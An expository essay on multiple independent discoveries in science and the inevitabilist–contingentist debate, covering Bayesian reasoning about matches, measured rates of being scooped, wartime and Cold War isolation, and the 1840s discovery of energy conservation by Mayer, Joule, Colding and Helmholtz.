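# Independent scientific discoveries and whether different minds arrive at the same concepts

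## Discoveries made twice, and two ways to explain them

In the early 1770s the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish found by experiment that the force between two electric charges weakens with the square of the distance between them, but he never published the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, a French military engineer who knew nothing of it, reached the same law with a different apparatus and published it in 1785. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on the sociologist Robert Merton, recounts how others later rediscovered many of Cavendish's unpublished findings.

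In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science contains thousands of "multiples", discoveries that two or more people or groups make independently, whether in the same year or generations apart. He thought "singletons", discoveries that only one person or group ever makes, were the exception. Several people also came upon the idea of multiples independently, and Merton's list of them includes Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein.

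Philosophers care about multiples because they seem to be evidence about the world. If people working separately keep reaching the same result, perhaps there was only one result to reach. The same idea appears in artificial intelligence research. Some researchers expect the structure of the world to lead a wide variety of minds to the same concepts (the natural abstraction hypothesis). Others expect this only of learners under similar pressures in similar environments (the convergent abstraction hypothesis).

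Here, a concept is a way of grouping or describing things that a thinker uses to predict and explain. Two discoverers can agree on a single fact, a formula or a concept without agreeing on the other two. Facts are the easiest to agree on. In 1856, the chemist William Perkin patented a recipe for a purple dye, mauve. Even Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of physics who believes that science could have gone very differently, grants in *Science, Contingency and Ontology* (2009) that any being anywhere in the universe who mixed the same chemicals and left them to stand would get the same black sludge containing the dye. He also thought the recipe was a better example for his opponents than a theoretical construct like Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism.

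Cavendish and Coulomb arrived at the same mathematical law, but their concepts of electricity differed. Cavendish thought of it as one elastic fluid, of which a body could hold too much or too little. Coulomb preferred two fluids, one for each kind of charge.

### What a match is worth as evidence

If two people reach the same result, one explanation is that what they found exists and has only one structure, so any competent inquiry would have found it. The other is that they already had so much in common that they would have agreed anyway. These shared conditions are data, instruments, education, goals, senses and brains, or, for an AI system, training data and architecture.

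Merton mostly explains multiples by shared conditions. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated in a culture and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Scientists far apart are responding to "much the same social and intellectual forces". On this account, a multiple is good evidence that the discovery would still have been made if either discoverer had been absent, but it leaves open whether it would have been made without the culture that trained them both.

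Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a way to say how much a match should count. Let F be the hypothesis that the world forces the result, S the hypothesis that it does not and that only shared conditions are at work, and M the match. Then:

P(F | M) / P(S | M) = [P(F) / P(S)] × [P(M | F) / P(M | S)]

The left side is the odds on F after the match, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The last bracket is the factor by which the match changes those odds. If the world forces the result, two successful inquiries must agree, so P(M | F) is 1 and the factor depends only on P(M | S).

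Two students of one teacher, with the same textbook and instruments, might agree 90% of the time even if other good answers were available. Their match would then favour F by 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1, which raises a 50% belief in F to only about 53%. Two people from traditions with little in common might have shared conditions that would produce a match only 5% of the time. Their match would favour F by 1/0.05, or 20 to 1, which raises the same 50% belief to about 95%.

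Each additional case of the weak kind adds little evidence. It would take 29 matches at 90% to outweigh a single match at 5%. Even that overstates the weak matches, because it treats each one as independent when all of them may trace back to one textbook. Gregory Radick, a historian of biology, wrote in *Other Histories, Other Biologies* (2005) that a conclusion looks more inevitable the more historical paths converge on it, and the more independent those paths are. The arithmetic suggests that independence matters more than the number of paths.

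Nobody can look up P(M | S) for a real case. Historians have to estimate it from teachers, libraries and letters, and reasonable people will reach different numbers. They also have to decide what counts as a match. The philosopher Katherina Kinzel, in *State of the field* (2015), observed that convergence supports inevitability only if the paths were truly independent and also led to the same theory, and that a critic can dispute either condition. Loose matches are easy to find. Cavendish and Coulomb both thought of electricity as some kind of fluid, but fluids were a standard way to think about such things in their century. Kinzel also discussed a subtler worry from the philosopher Léna Soler, that scientists who try to reconcile two theories often change them in the process. A likeness that is plain today may therefore date from after the discovery.

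### Inevitabilism and contingentism

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the general problem its usual form. He named the two opposing positions in his book *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), he asked whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least implicitly contain or imply the same results. He deliberately left the paper without a conclusion, but he considered the question one of the few serious philosophical issues in the "science wars", the quarrels of the 1990s over how far scientific knowledge is a social product.

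Inevitabilists think any successful inquiry into a subject would reach essentially the results we have. The physicist Steven Weinberg is the usual example. He wrote that research in physics follows the "pull of reality" and will arrive at a final theory whatever culture it starts from. But he allowed, as Kinzel notes, that a collapse in funding could stop particle physics altogether. Another physicist, Sheldon Glashow, imagined intelligent aliens and expected their physical laws to correspond to ours.

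Contingentists think an equally successful science could have reached essentially different results. In *Constructing Quarks* (1984), Pickering argued that particle physics could have flourished without quarks, the particles that physicists now place inside protons and neutrons. On his account, scientists adjust their theories, their instruments and their understanding of the instruments until everything fits together, and more than one good fit is possible. He later described the world as containing indefinitely many islands of stability, procedures that work reliably once someone has found them. Someone given aniline and bichromate and told to make a purple dye may well arrive at Perkin's recipe, but the task arises only if somebody wants a dye.

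In *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science*, Trizio set three conditions for a rival to our science to be worth arguing about: it must concern the same subject, be as successful, and conflict with our science rather than add to it or rename its parts. Weak inevitabilism, as he defined it, holds that our own history, given where it began, could not have led to such a rival, while strong inevitabilism holds that no such rival is possible for anyone, including aliens. Most multiple discoveries involve people with similar schooling, so they bear at best on the weak version.

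Hacking had invited his readers to score themselves from 1 (strong inevitabilist) to 5 (strong contingentist), and gave himself a 2. This was a mistake, according to Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*. Contingency, he argued, is a "what" question and not a "how much" question. He distinguished five things that someone might call contingent:

- the details of scientists' lives, which he called trivial contingency
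- the institutions and social structures of science (sociocultural)
- its instruments, techniques and ways of working (methodological)
- the reading that scientists give to data which do not compel any one reading (interpretive)
- the theories themselves and what they claim about the world (theoretical)

An inevitabilist can accept the first four kinds without much discomfort, and the serious dispute is over theories. But the kinds can't be ranked on a single scale. One person may think methods are inevitable and interpretations contingent, while another thinks the reverse, and neither is more of a contingentist than the other.

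Hacking's position shows why the sorting is useful. As Martin reads him, history and culture determine which questions scientists ask, but nature determines the answers, which are more or less inevitable. This compromise is attractive, but it leaves the status of concepts unclear. Scientists use concepts to frame their questions, so if the questions are contingent, some of the concepts probably are too, however solid the answers are.

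Inevitabilists have their own difficulty, which is deciding how much the word "successful" should include. Ole Römer was serious and careful, but his work in the seventeenth century led to a speed of light of about 140,000 miles per second, against the modern value of about 186,000. An inevitabilist will reply that he would have got our value with our instruments. Hacking thought this close to "an empty platitude", because it amounts to saying that people who use our techniques and make no mistakes get our answers. Kidd (2015), in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility*, went further. He argued that each condition the inevitabilist adds (the questions, the concepts, the methods, the institutions) is itself a product of history, so anyone who calls a result inevitable given all of them is a contingentist after all. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, since every added condition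 pushes P(M | S) towards 1, and at 1 a match is no evidence at all.

### The demand for a rival science

Inevitabilists respond bluntly to talk of other possible sciences, with a demand Hacking phrased for them as "put up or shut up". They want anyone who claims that physics could have developed differently and been as successful to produce that alternative physics.

Contingentists sometimes respond by citing a theory that scientists abandoned early but that might have succeeded. The philosopher Steven French saw a dilemma in such examples. If the theory was only a sketch, nobody can say whether it would have succeeded, and if it was fully worked out, scientists presumably had good reasons to drop it. A rival theory that still has supporters today is stronger evidence, but a determined inevitabilist can always wait for the two theories to merge or for one of them to fail.

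Kidd preferred to reject the demand. Developing a science takes a great deal of money, a long time and a community of researchers, so no critic could produce a second one on request. Failing to produce one does not mean that none is possible. Soler made the related point that scientists are trained to settle on one theory and that they give little support to the others, so the historical record would contain few developed rivals even if many had been possible.

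Aylward (2019), in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, questioned the inevitabilist's right to make the demand in the first place. It puts the whole burden of proof on one side, which would be fair only if inevitabilism had earned the status of default. Aylward went through three possible grounds for that status and found none of them good enough:

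- Reality pulls inquiry towards the truth. Yet science has discarded many theories that were successful in their day.
- Reason and evidence leave scientists only one acceptable choice. Nobody has shown this, since scientists faced with an awkward result can often revise some other assumption and keep the theory.
- The idea was "in the air". This makes social circumstances do the forcing, and most people would call those circumstances contingent.

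A contingentist could equally ask for one result that could not have been otherwise. Kidd wanted contingentism to be the new default, while Aylward wanted no default and would judge each result on its own history. On Aylward's approach, genes might turn out to be contingent and electrons inevitable.

This seems right about the burden of proof, but actual rivals remain just as valuable as evidence. If the world forces a result, no equally successful and incompatible alternative should exist. Finding one would be close to decisive evidence that the world does not force that particular result, though we would learn little from it about the rest of science. The absence of a rival is weaker evidence, and how weak depends on whether anyone has looked for one. The philosopher Hasok Chang has proposed testing whether a result is unavoidable by deliberately trying to avoid it.

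### Why multiples fit both views

Multiples do not clearly favour inevitabilism. In *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), published in the newsletter Measure for Measure, Ulkar Aghayeva argued that they fit either view. She compared the dispute to one in evolutionary biology. Stephen Jay Gould held that if life's history ran again, even a minute change would lead to a different outcome. Simon Conway Morris held that life's problems have few good solutions and that lineages will find them from almost any starting point, which is similar to how inevitabilists explain multiples.

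A contingentist can explain multiple discoveries just as easily. Scientists working on the same question in the same field share the same background knowledge. Even if they have never heard of each other, they are searching the same small part of the range of possible theories, so it is unsurprising that they reach the same result. There may be equally good theories elsewhere that nobody has considered. Aghayeva concluded that multiples don't favor either view.

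That holds for multiples as a class, but it is too strong for each one taken singly. Her argument amounts to saying that P(M | S) is high among people in the same field, and it is not equally high everywhere. Colleagues who read the same journals are near one end of the range, and peoples who never met are near the other. What a given multiple is worth has to come from its own details, and three questions bring most of them out:

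1. What did the discoverers share before they began? The answer gives a rough value for P(M | S), and it has to cover goals and habits of thought as well as books and instruments.
2. How alike were their results, and how alike were their concepts? Agreement on a measurement or an equation can sit on top of quite different pictures of the world, as it did with Cavendish and Coulomb.
3. Did a workable alternative exist? It would have to meet Trizio's conditions: the same subject, comparable success and a real conflict with the accepted view. If there was one, something other than the world picked the winner. If there was none, the case for forcing is only as good as the search that failed to find one.

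## How often discoveries are repeated, and what isolation does

The best-known evidence for multiples is Ogburn and Thomas's list, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They concluded, as Merton later did, that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist.

By 1961 Merton had 264 cases and was making a stronger claim, that every discovery is in principle a multiple, including those that appear to be singletons. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton saw singletons as "forestalled multiples", which other people would have reached if nobody had published first. On this view, someone else would have made Darwin's discovery if he had not. Part of Merton's evidence was that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would make little sense unless they expected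 others to make the same discoveries soon. He still left some room for genius. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he called one genius the equivalent of a considerable array of lesser scientists, so a genius speeds science up without being indispensable to it.

This claim is hard to test. A discovery made several times supports it, and so does a discovery made only once, if others would have made it had the first not been published. Merton himself called the claim an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes him and favors looking instead at individual theorems and the clever people who found them.

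A longer list would not show how often discoveries are repeated, because it would still leave out the discoveries made only once. Merton's 264 multiples would be 26% of all discoveries if scientists had made 1,000 in the period he covered, and about 0.3% if they had made 100,000. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that several people can have the same idea, since their compilers never tried to survey all ideas. Compilers also tend to start from famous discoveries, which may not be typical.

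### How many multiples chance would produce

The historian Derek Price and the psychologist Dean Simonton asked how many multiples would turn up by luck. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach and that scientists complete 1,000 successful searches, each of which lands on one of the discoveries at random. Some discoveries will get several finders and others none. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, gives the share that get exactly k finders:

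P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here μ is the average number of finders per possible discovery, which in this example is 1.

| Finders | Possible discoveries, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 368 |
| One | 368 |
| Two | 184 |
| Three or more | 80 |

Each of the 1,000 possible discoveries in this imaginary world has a 37% chance of never being made. Scientists make 632 of them and miss the other 368. Of the 632, 264 (42%) are multiples, and a historian who saw that figure might well conclude, wrongly, that discoveries are inevitable. Singletons are also common, even though no scientist forestalls another, so they don't need the kind of special explanation Merton thought they did.

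A weakness of the model is that historians cannot observe the first row, the discoveries that nobody makes. Adding another 1,000 possible discoveries that nobody will ever look for would raise the share that nobody makes from 37% to 68% without changing any count of actual discoveries. The same historical record can therefore fit very different assumptions about what science has missed.

The assumption that every discovery is equally easy to make also looks wrong. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared the Poisson curve with four sets of data, including Merton's cases, 1,434 cases that Simonton gathered by hand over a decade, and a set of protein structures. All four had a long tail, with a few discoveries having far more finders than equal chances would predict.

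### Measured rates

To measure how often discoveries are repeated, researchers need a defined body of work and a way to find the duplicates in it. Hagstrom (1974), in *Competition in Science*, asked scientists directly. In his survey of 1,947 American academics in the spring of 1966, 63% said they had been "anticipated", or scooped, at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Clancy estimates that the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%, assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects. This is consistent with the career figure, since someone who carries out 40 projects at a risk of 2.5% each has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

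Surveys depend on memory and on each scientist's idea of what counts as the same discovery. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used better evidence from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these researchers to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps it confidential until publication. The deposit records therefore show when two teams had finished the same protein without seeing each other's result, even if the losing team never published. From 1999 to 2017, just under 5% of about 67,000 projects took part in such a race, and the chance of being scooped was 2.9%. These figures leave out teams that learned of a rival's structure before depositing their own, so the true amount of duplicated effort was larger.

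Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, built a vocabulary of the field from papers published between 1991 and 2006, then searched papers from the next five years for technical words that were not in it. Clancy reports that 3,488 of these new words appeared again in a later year, and that 197 of those (5.6%) had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. He thinks the true figure is closer to 2 to 3%, because an author who uses a new word in two papers is counted twice. Painter and colleagues also examined five words that caught on especially well, including "epigenome" and "exome". Of the 22 papers that introduced them, 19 had no authors in common with the others and no citations to or from them.

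The remaining two methods give much lower numbers, though neither gives a reliable rate. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, searched the biomedical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, which is less than 0.04%. But a pair counted only if both papers had at least five citations and the full text was available for at least three papers citing both. Nobody knows how many papers met those conditions. If only 1 in 100 did, the rate would be nearly 4%. Hill and Stein add that this method misses any race in which the loser's work was never published or attracted few citations.

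Patent disputes give one measure of how often inventions are duplicated. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Clancy counts 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, equivalent to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a comparable period. This is probably far too low an estimate of duplication, because an inventor who discovers that someone has already applied may never file.

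More recently, Li and colleagues used citations to study multiples on a larger scale. They started from the disruption index, which measures how often later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. They selected 12,564 highly cited papers with high scores and counted two of them as multiples if both had displaced the same earlier paper. They concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their definition is too loose to support that conclusion, because two papers can make the same predecessor obsolete in different ways. Their best-known pair, Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix and one by Franklin and Gosling, was not independent, since Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray evidence.

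*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) showed that the disruption index can also hide real multiples. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in papers that cited each other. Those two citations dropped both papers to about the bottom 1% for disruption, because anyone who cited the two together appeared to be relying on older work. Both would otherwise have ranked in the top 4%.

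Kim and colleagues instead compared papers by the whole network of work that followed from them. Among about 330,000 physics papers, they found 18,417 pairs that came out in the same year and were each other's closest match. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations by hand. Of these, 34 were independent discoveries, and 30 were cases of the same authors spreading one finding over several papers. The method is good for finding multiples, but automatic counts can include papers that aren't independent discoveries. Like Merton's list, the results don't give a rate, because they include only papers with a close match.

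The estimates from Hagstrom's survey and the protein records deserve the most weight. They put the rate at 2 to 3% per project, far below the 42% in the chance model. The gap may exist because few people are looking for most ideas, in which case many ideas would go undiscovered. Or many people may be looking for each idea, but the others drop it as soon as one of them publishes, as Merton believed.

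His argument from the behaviour of scientists doesn't help much here, because scientists overestimate the danger of being scooped. When Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to estimate the chance that a very promising project would be scooped between completion and publication, the average answer was 27%, but the actual figure for comparable projects was about 8%. This fear affects how openly people work. Hong and Walsh (2008), in *For Money or Glory?*, found that in 1998 only 13% of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work, and that such secrecy was most closely related to worry about being scooped.

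### Whether someone else would have found it

Clancy asked what happens to an idea if its discoverer drops it. Suppose a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3% risk of being scooped. If the discoverer gives up and the risk stays the same each year, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within n years is (1 − p)^n, where p is the yearly risk. Over 20 years that chance is 54% to 67%, so most such ideas would still be unpublished. If the project takes two years and the 2 to 3% risk is spread over both, the chance rises to between 74% and 82%.

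Patents offer a rough check, since examiners reject applications for inventions that already exist. Examiners cited about 14% of a large sample of American patents as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Many applicants can get round such a rejection by narrowing their claims. After allowing for this, Clancy estimated that at most about 8% of patents are reinvented in a decade, or 0.8% a year. He put little weight on the number. Some of the applicants may have been adapting a patent they knew about, and other people who could have reinvented something probably searched the records first and stopped.

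| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Source of the figure | Chance that it is still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Rejected patent applications | 85% |
| 2% | Lower figure for academic papers | 67% |
| 3% | Higher figure for academic papers | 54% |
| 10% | Clancy's illustration for important papers | 12% |

Clancy considered his range for academic papers to be on the high side, but for proteins it may be too low. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the risk during the wait between depositing a structure and releasing it, which usually lasts two to six months. If the wait is four months and the risk is constant, the yearly figure is about 8.5%, and the chance that a structure is still unfound after 20 years drops to about 17%. Structural biology has unusually clear questions, so these figures can't be generalized to all of science, but they suggest that the yearly rate is much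 less certain than the calculation makes it look.

The rate of repeated discovery also differs greatly between ideas, and important ideas get more attempts. Papers on proteins that teams raced to study received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Citations come only after publication, so in a companion study Hill and Stein predicted each protein's importance from what scientists could have known before they started. According to Clancy, proteins with higher predicted importance attracted many more teams, and the busiest group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Among the scientists Hagstrom studied, those who were cited more were more likely to have been scooped. More valuable patents were also more likely to block later applications.

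If an idea has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years is only 12%. Clancy concluded that the main trunk of science is robust but its branches and twigs are not. The exceptions are ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for these, so if the one person working on such an idea gives up, nobody else may try for a very long time.

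This reading seems reasonable, but it supports the inevitabilists' view less than they might hope. Many teams work on the same protein because they already agree that it matters, perhaps for medicine. A common goal is one of the shared conditions, so both sides should expect a higher rate for important ideas.

### War and the Iron Curtain

All these rates come from scientists who can read each other's work. Twice in the twentieth century, politics cut large scientific communities off from each other, and these cases give some idea of what each community would discover without the other.

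The first separation came with the First World War. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied its effects in a 2018 paper that Clancy describes. Journals from enemy countries began to arrive more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%.

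To see whether the two sides were still working on the same topics, the economists translated paper titles into English, reduced the words to their stems and used a statistical method to score how similar any two titles were in topic. They then compared each paper with the five most similar titles from its own country, from allied countries and from the enemy side. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to their closest matches from Germany and the other Central Powers as to their closest American matches. Similarity to enemy papers then declined steadily until the end of the war. After the war it stopped falling but did not fully recover. Relations were still cold in those years, and joint conferences were rare.

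So within a few years, scientists with nearly the same training had drifted apart in what they studied. If the state of knowledge in 1914 had dictated the next steps, the two sides should have stayed closer together. But the war also led governments to want different things from their scientists and created different shortages, so some of the drift might have happened even with perfect communication. Titles also show what scientists studied, not what they concluded. Two groups working on different problems don't necessarily disagree, so the drift is compatible with the view of an inevitabilist such as Hacking, who thought that history shapes the questions and nature the answers.

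The Cold War separation lasted much longer. For what each side had missed, Clancy draws on a 2012 paper by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, who studied the American mathematicians who encountered Soviet work after 1990. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov spent four decades building a school that attracted students such as Vladimir Arnold, who solved the thirteenth problem on David Hilbert's famous list and opened a new field, symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then learned from a Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a great deal of work on such problems.

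These gaps stayed open for decades in a large, well-funded community that was at least sometimes looking, but a few examples can't establish what proportion of Soviet results Americans had missed. The isolation was incomplete, and some results were found on both sides, such as the one Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin reached separately. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more often, but neither the number of papers nor the citations they received changed much overall. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have crossed the border, or that the Americans may have found them independently. To help distinguish these explanations, he proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart.

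The Soviet case matters for concepts because Americans could understand and use the new results when the border opened. Diaconis spoke of "a totally fresh set of insights", but they were insights into a problem he already had. Both communities had inherited the same mathematics from before the separation and had added to it in different places. In Trizio's terms they were not rivals, because their work did not conflict.

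### Rates and concepts

Counting repeated discoveries requires a test for when two discoveries are the same, and the tests used here presuppose a good deal of agreement. Hill and Stein treated proteins as the same if their amino acid sequences were at least 50% similar. In one of the races they studied, a team at the University of California, Irvine, published the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein in 2013, two months before a team at Leiden University did. The Leiden team reported that the position and orientation of the two molecules in the Irvine structure were "essentially identical" to those in its own.

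That is good evidence about how those two proteins fit together, but almost none about whether another scientific tradition would divide living matter into proteins and amino acids, because both teams had learned to do so long before they began. The words that Painter and colleagues traced have the same limitation. "Exome" and "epigenome" were new to evolutionary medicine but already in use elsewhere, so several authors in the sample independently borrowed a concept, and none had to invent one.

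There is also direct evidence that shared conditions raise the rate. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers from competing firms who developed the standards for mobile phone networks. The engineers had similar training, and all the firms received the same documents after each meeting, but attendance lists showed which inventors had attended. Firms were more likely to produce similar inventions after receiving the same information. When the inventors had also attended the same meeting, the likelihood rose up to about fivefold. Kang and Bekkers could not observe conversations, so they assumed that people at the same meeting had talked to each other. Even so, a count of matching inventions partly measures contact, so a high rate is weak support for inevitabilism.

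Low rates of repeated discovery don't support contingentism either. If nobody else would have made most discoveries for another 20 years, then luck has a good deal to do with which parts of science exist at a given date. But a missing discovery only leaves science incomplete, and doesn't show that a rival science with different concepts was possible.

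## The conservation of energy

Energy can change form, as when a hammer blow warms a nail, but the total in an isolated system never changes. Several people published something like this principle in the 1840s. Nobody had a settled concept of energy when they began, so their work is a better test than a protein structure of whether separate inquiries reach the same concepts.

The historian Thomas Kuhn made it a standard example of a multiple in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959). He named twelve "pioneers", most of whom worked between 1830 and 1850. Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, quotes the passage in which Kuhn described what they did:

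- Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced a general principle between 1842 and 1847 and applied it with numbers.
- Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn held that heat and work can turn into each other at a fixed rate, and each calculated a value for it.
- Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig described a single "force" that appears as heat, electricity or motion and that nothing can create or destroy.

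At the time, "force" could mean a push or a pull, motion, heat, or roughly what physicists now call energy.

Kuhn chose people whose contemporaries or immediate successors credited them with independently reaching a significant part of the principle. He added Carnot and Hirn because he thought their work would have earned the same credit if others had known of it. Carnot died in 1832, and the notes containing his figure for the mechanical equivalent of heat were not published until 1878.

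### Four routes

Mayer was a German doctor. At ten, he had tried to build a water wheel that would pump its own water back up, but no arrangement of gears worked. Fowler, in *The Discovery of Energy Conservation*, thinks the lesson that a machine can't produce work from nothing stayed with him. In 1840 Mayer sailed to the Dutch East Indies as a ship's doctor. When he bled sick sailors there, the blood from their veins was almost as bright as blood from arteries. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier had explained body heat as a slow burning of food, which darkens the blood in the veins. Mayer concluded that the body burns less food in a hot climate because it needs less heat.

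He then tried to balance the food burned against the heat produced. A person who turns a rusty wheel heats the axle, so that heat has to count too. But someone who works just as hard raising a bucket from a well with a well-oiled wheel produces almost no heat outside the body. The food and heat balance only if raising the bucket is equivalent to a definite amount of heat. Other people had made similar observations of blood without reaching any such theory, according to the grant database Grantome's summary of research by the historian Kenneth Caneva.

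To find the rate of exchange, Mayer used French measurements on gases. A gas needs more heat to warm by one degree if it is free to expand and lift a piston (C_p) than if its volume is fixed (C_v). Mayer took the extra heat to be what the gas spends on lifting the piston:

mechanical equivalent of heat = work done on the piston / (C_p − C_v)

In *Remarks on the Forces of Inorganic Nature* (1842), Mayer calculated that warming water from 0 to 1 °C takes as much energy as an equal weight releases in falling about 365 metres. The modern figure is about 427 metres. His method was sound, but his figure was too low because the measurements he relied on overstated the extra heat air needs when it expands as it warms.

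Joule, a brewer's son in Manchester, began with electric motors, which he hoped would replace steam engines. He measured how much work they did for each pound of zinc that the battery consumed, but at best, five pounds of zinc did the work of one pound of coal. He also studied the heat that a current produces in a wire. Most people then thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, and could suppose that it flowed out of the battery with the current. But the wire also became hot when Joule moved it past a magnet to generate the current. There was no battery to supply the caloric, so he suspected that the heat came from the work of moving the wire.

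In 1843 Joule used falling weights to turn a magneto-electric machine and compared their work with the heat produced. *On the Calorific Effects of Magneto-Electricity* reported thirteen results, ranging from 587 to 1,040 foot-pounds for warming a pound of water by 1 °F, with a mean of 838. (A foot-pound is the work of raising one pound by one foot.) Joule attributed the wide scatter to experimental error. He also forced water through small holes in a piston and got 770 foot-pounds. These results alone might not have persuaded a sceptic, but Joule was also confident because he believed that the "grand agents of nature" were indestructible "by the Creator's fiat".

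Joule later stopped using electricity and instead stirred liquids with a paddle wheel driven by weights. *The Conservation of Energy*, a textbook chapter by the historians Peter Bowler and Iwan Rhys Morus, gives his 1845 result as 890 foot-pounds. His later results with water, sperm oil and mercury were much closer together, all between 781 and 788. He settled on 772 in *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* in 1850.

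Colding, a Danish engineer, started from the religious belief that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and must therefore be imperishable. According to Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, Colding took this idea in 1840 to his teacher Hans Christian Ørsted, the discoverer of electromagnetism, who received it coolly and advised him to do experiments first. Colding measured the heat from friction and reported in 1843 that it was strictly proportional to the work expended. He knew nothing of Mayer or Joule at the time. He calculated a mechanical equivalent in 1847, but his first paper was not published until 1856, and then only in Danish.

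Helmholtz was a doctor as well as a physicist, and he came to the subject partly through physiology. Many physiologists believed that living things had a special vital force. If that force could do work without using anything up, an animal would be a perpetual motion machine. But his memoir of 1847 was for physicists, and Helmholtz, in *On the Conservation of Force*, argued mainly from mechanics:

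1. No arrangement of bodies can go on producing work from nothing.
2. Suppose bodies move from one arrangement to another and then back. The work gained on the way out must equal the work spent on the way back. Otherwise someone could repeat the cycle and collect the difference for ever.
3. The work therefore depends only on the two arrangements, whatever path the bodies take between them.
4. This holds in general only if particles attract or repel each other along the line between them, with a strength that depends only on their distance.

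For a particle that moves from distance r to distance R under an attraction φ, and whose speed changes from q to Q, he obtained:

½mQ² − ½mq² = −∫ φ dr (from r to R)

The left side is the gain in *vis viva* ("living force", now called kinetic energy), and the right side is the loss in what Helmholtz called tensions (now potential energy). Since the gain equals the loss, the sum of *vis viva* and tensions is constant.

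Most of the numerical results are easy to compare when converted to Mayer's unit, the height from which water must fall to warm by 1 °C.

| Source | Method | Height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Carnot, before 1832 | Unpublished notes | 370 |
| Mayer, 1842 | Specific heats of gases | 365 |
| Joule, 1843 | Electric currents from a turning magnet | 460 |
| Colding, 1847 | Friction | 377 |
| Joule, 1850 | Stirred water | 424 |
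| Modern value | | 427 |

Carnot's and Mayer's figures for the mechanical equivalent of heat are within 2% of each other, and both are about 14% too low. If Carnot, like Mayer, relied on French data about gases, which seems likely, their figures may agree more because of the data than because of the nature of heat. The agreement among Joule's results from stirring water, oil and mercury is better evidence about the nature of heat, since these liquids have little in common.

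### What Mayer and Helmholtz thought was conserved

Mayer and Helmholtz would both have said that nothing is lost when a stone falls and warms the ground, but they would have meant different things by this.

Mayer thought causes were conserved. He began with the maxim that a cause equals its effect. If a cause c produces an effect e, then c = e, and if e causes f, then e = f. No term in such a chain can become zero. He called these causes forces and described them as indestructible, convertible objects without weight. A raised stone has "falling force" in proportion to its mass and height, and this force turns into motion and then into heat. Mayer did not count gravity as a force, because it produces effects without diminishing. He also rejected the idea that heat is a kind of motion. He thought motion must stop being motion before it can become heat.

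For Helmholtz, a force was a push or pull between particles, so gravity was a perfect example. Forces in this sense don't turn into anything. Instead, the sum of *vis viva* and tensions stays constant because of how the forces vary with distance. He wanted to explain all natural phenomena in terms of moving particles and the forces between them, so he could not treat heat as a separate kind of object.

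The two men could have calculated the same speed for the falling stone and the same warming of the ground. They agreed about the quantities but disagreed about what those quantities measured, much as Cavendish and Coulomb had about electric charge.

Colding's total, unlike either of theirs, included mental forces. In an 1856 lecture he counted thinking as work that draws on the forces of nature. He said that the supply of heat, electricity and mechanical work had to decline as intellectual life developed, and that only the sum of physical and mental forces was constant. Kragh points out that this makes what physicists later called energy a shrinking quantity. On that reading, Colding denied the conservation of energy, although Kuhn counts him among its four main discoverers.

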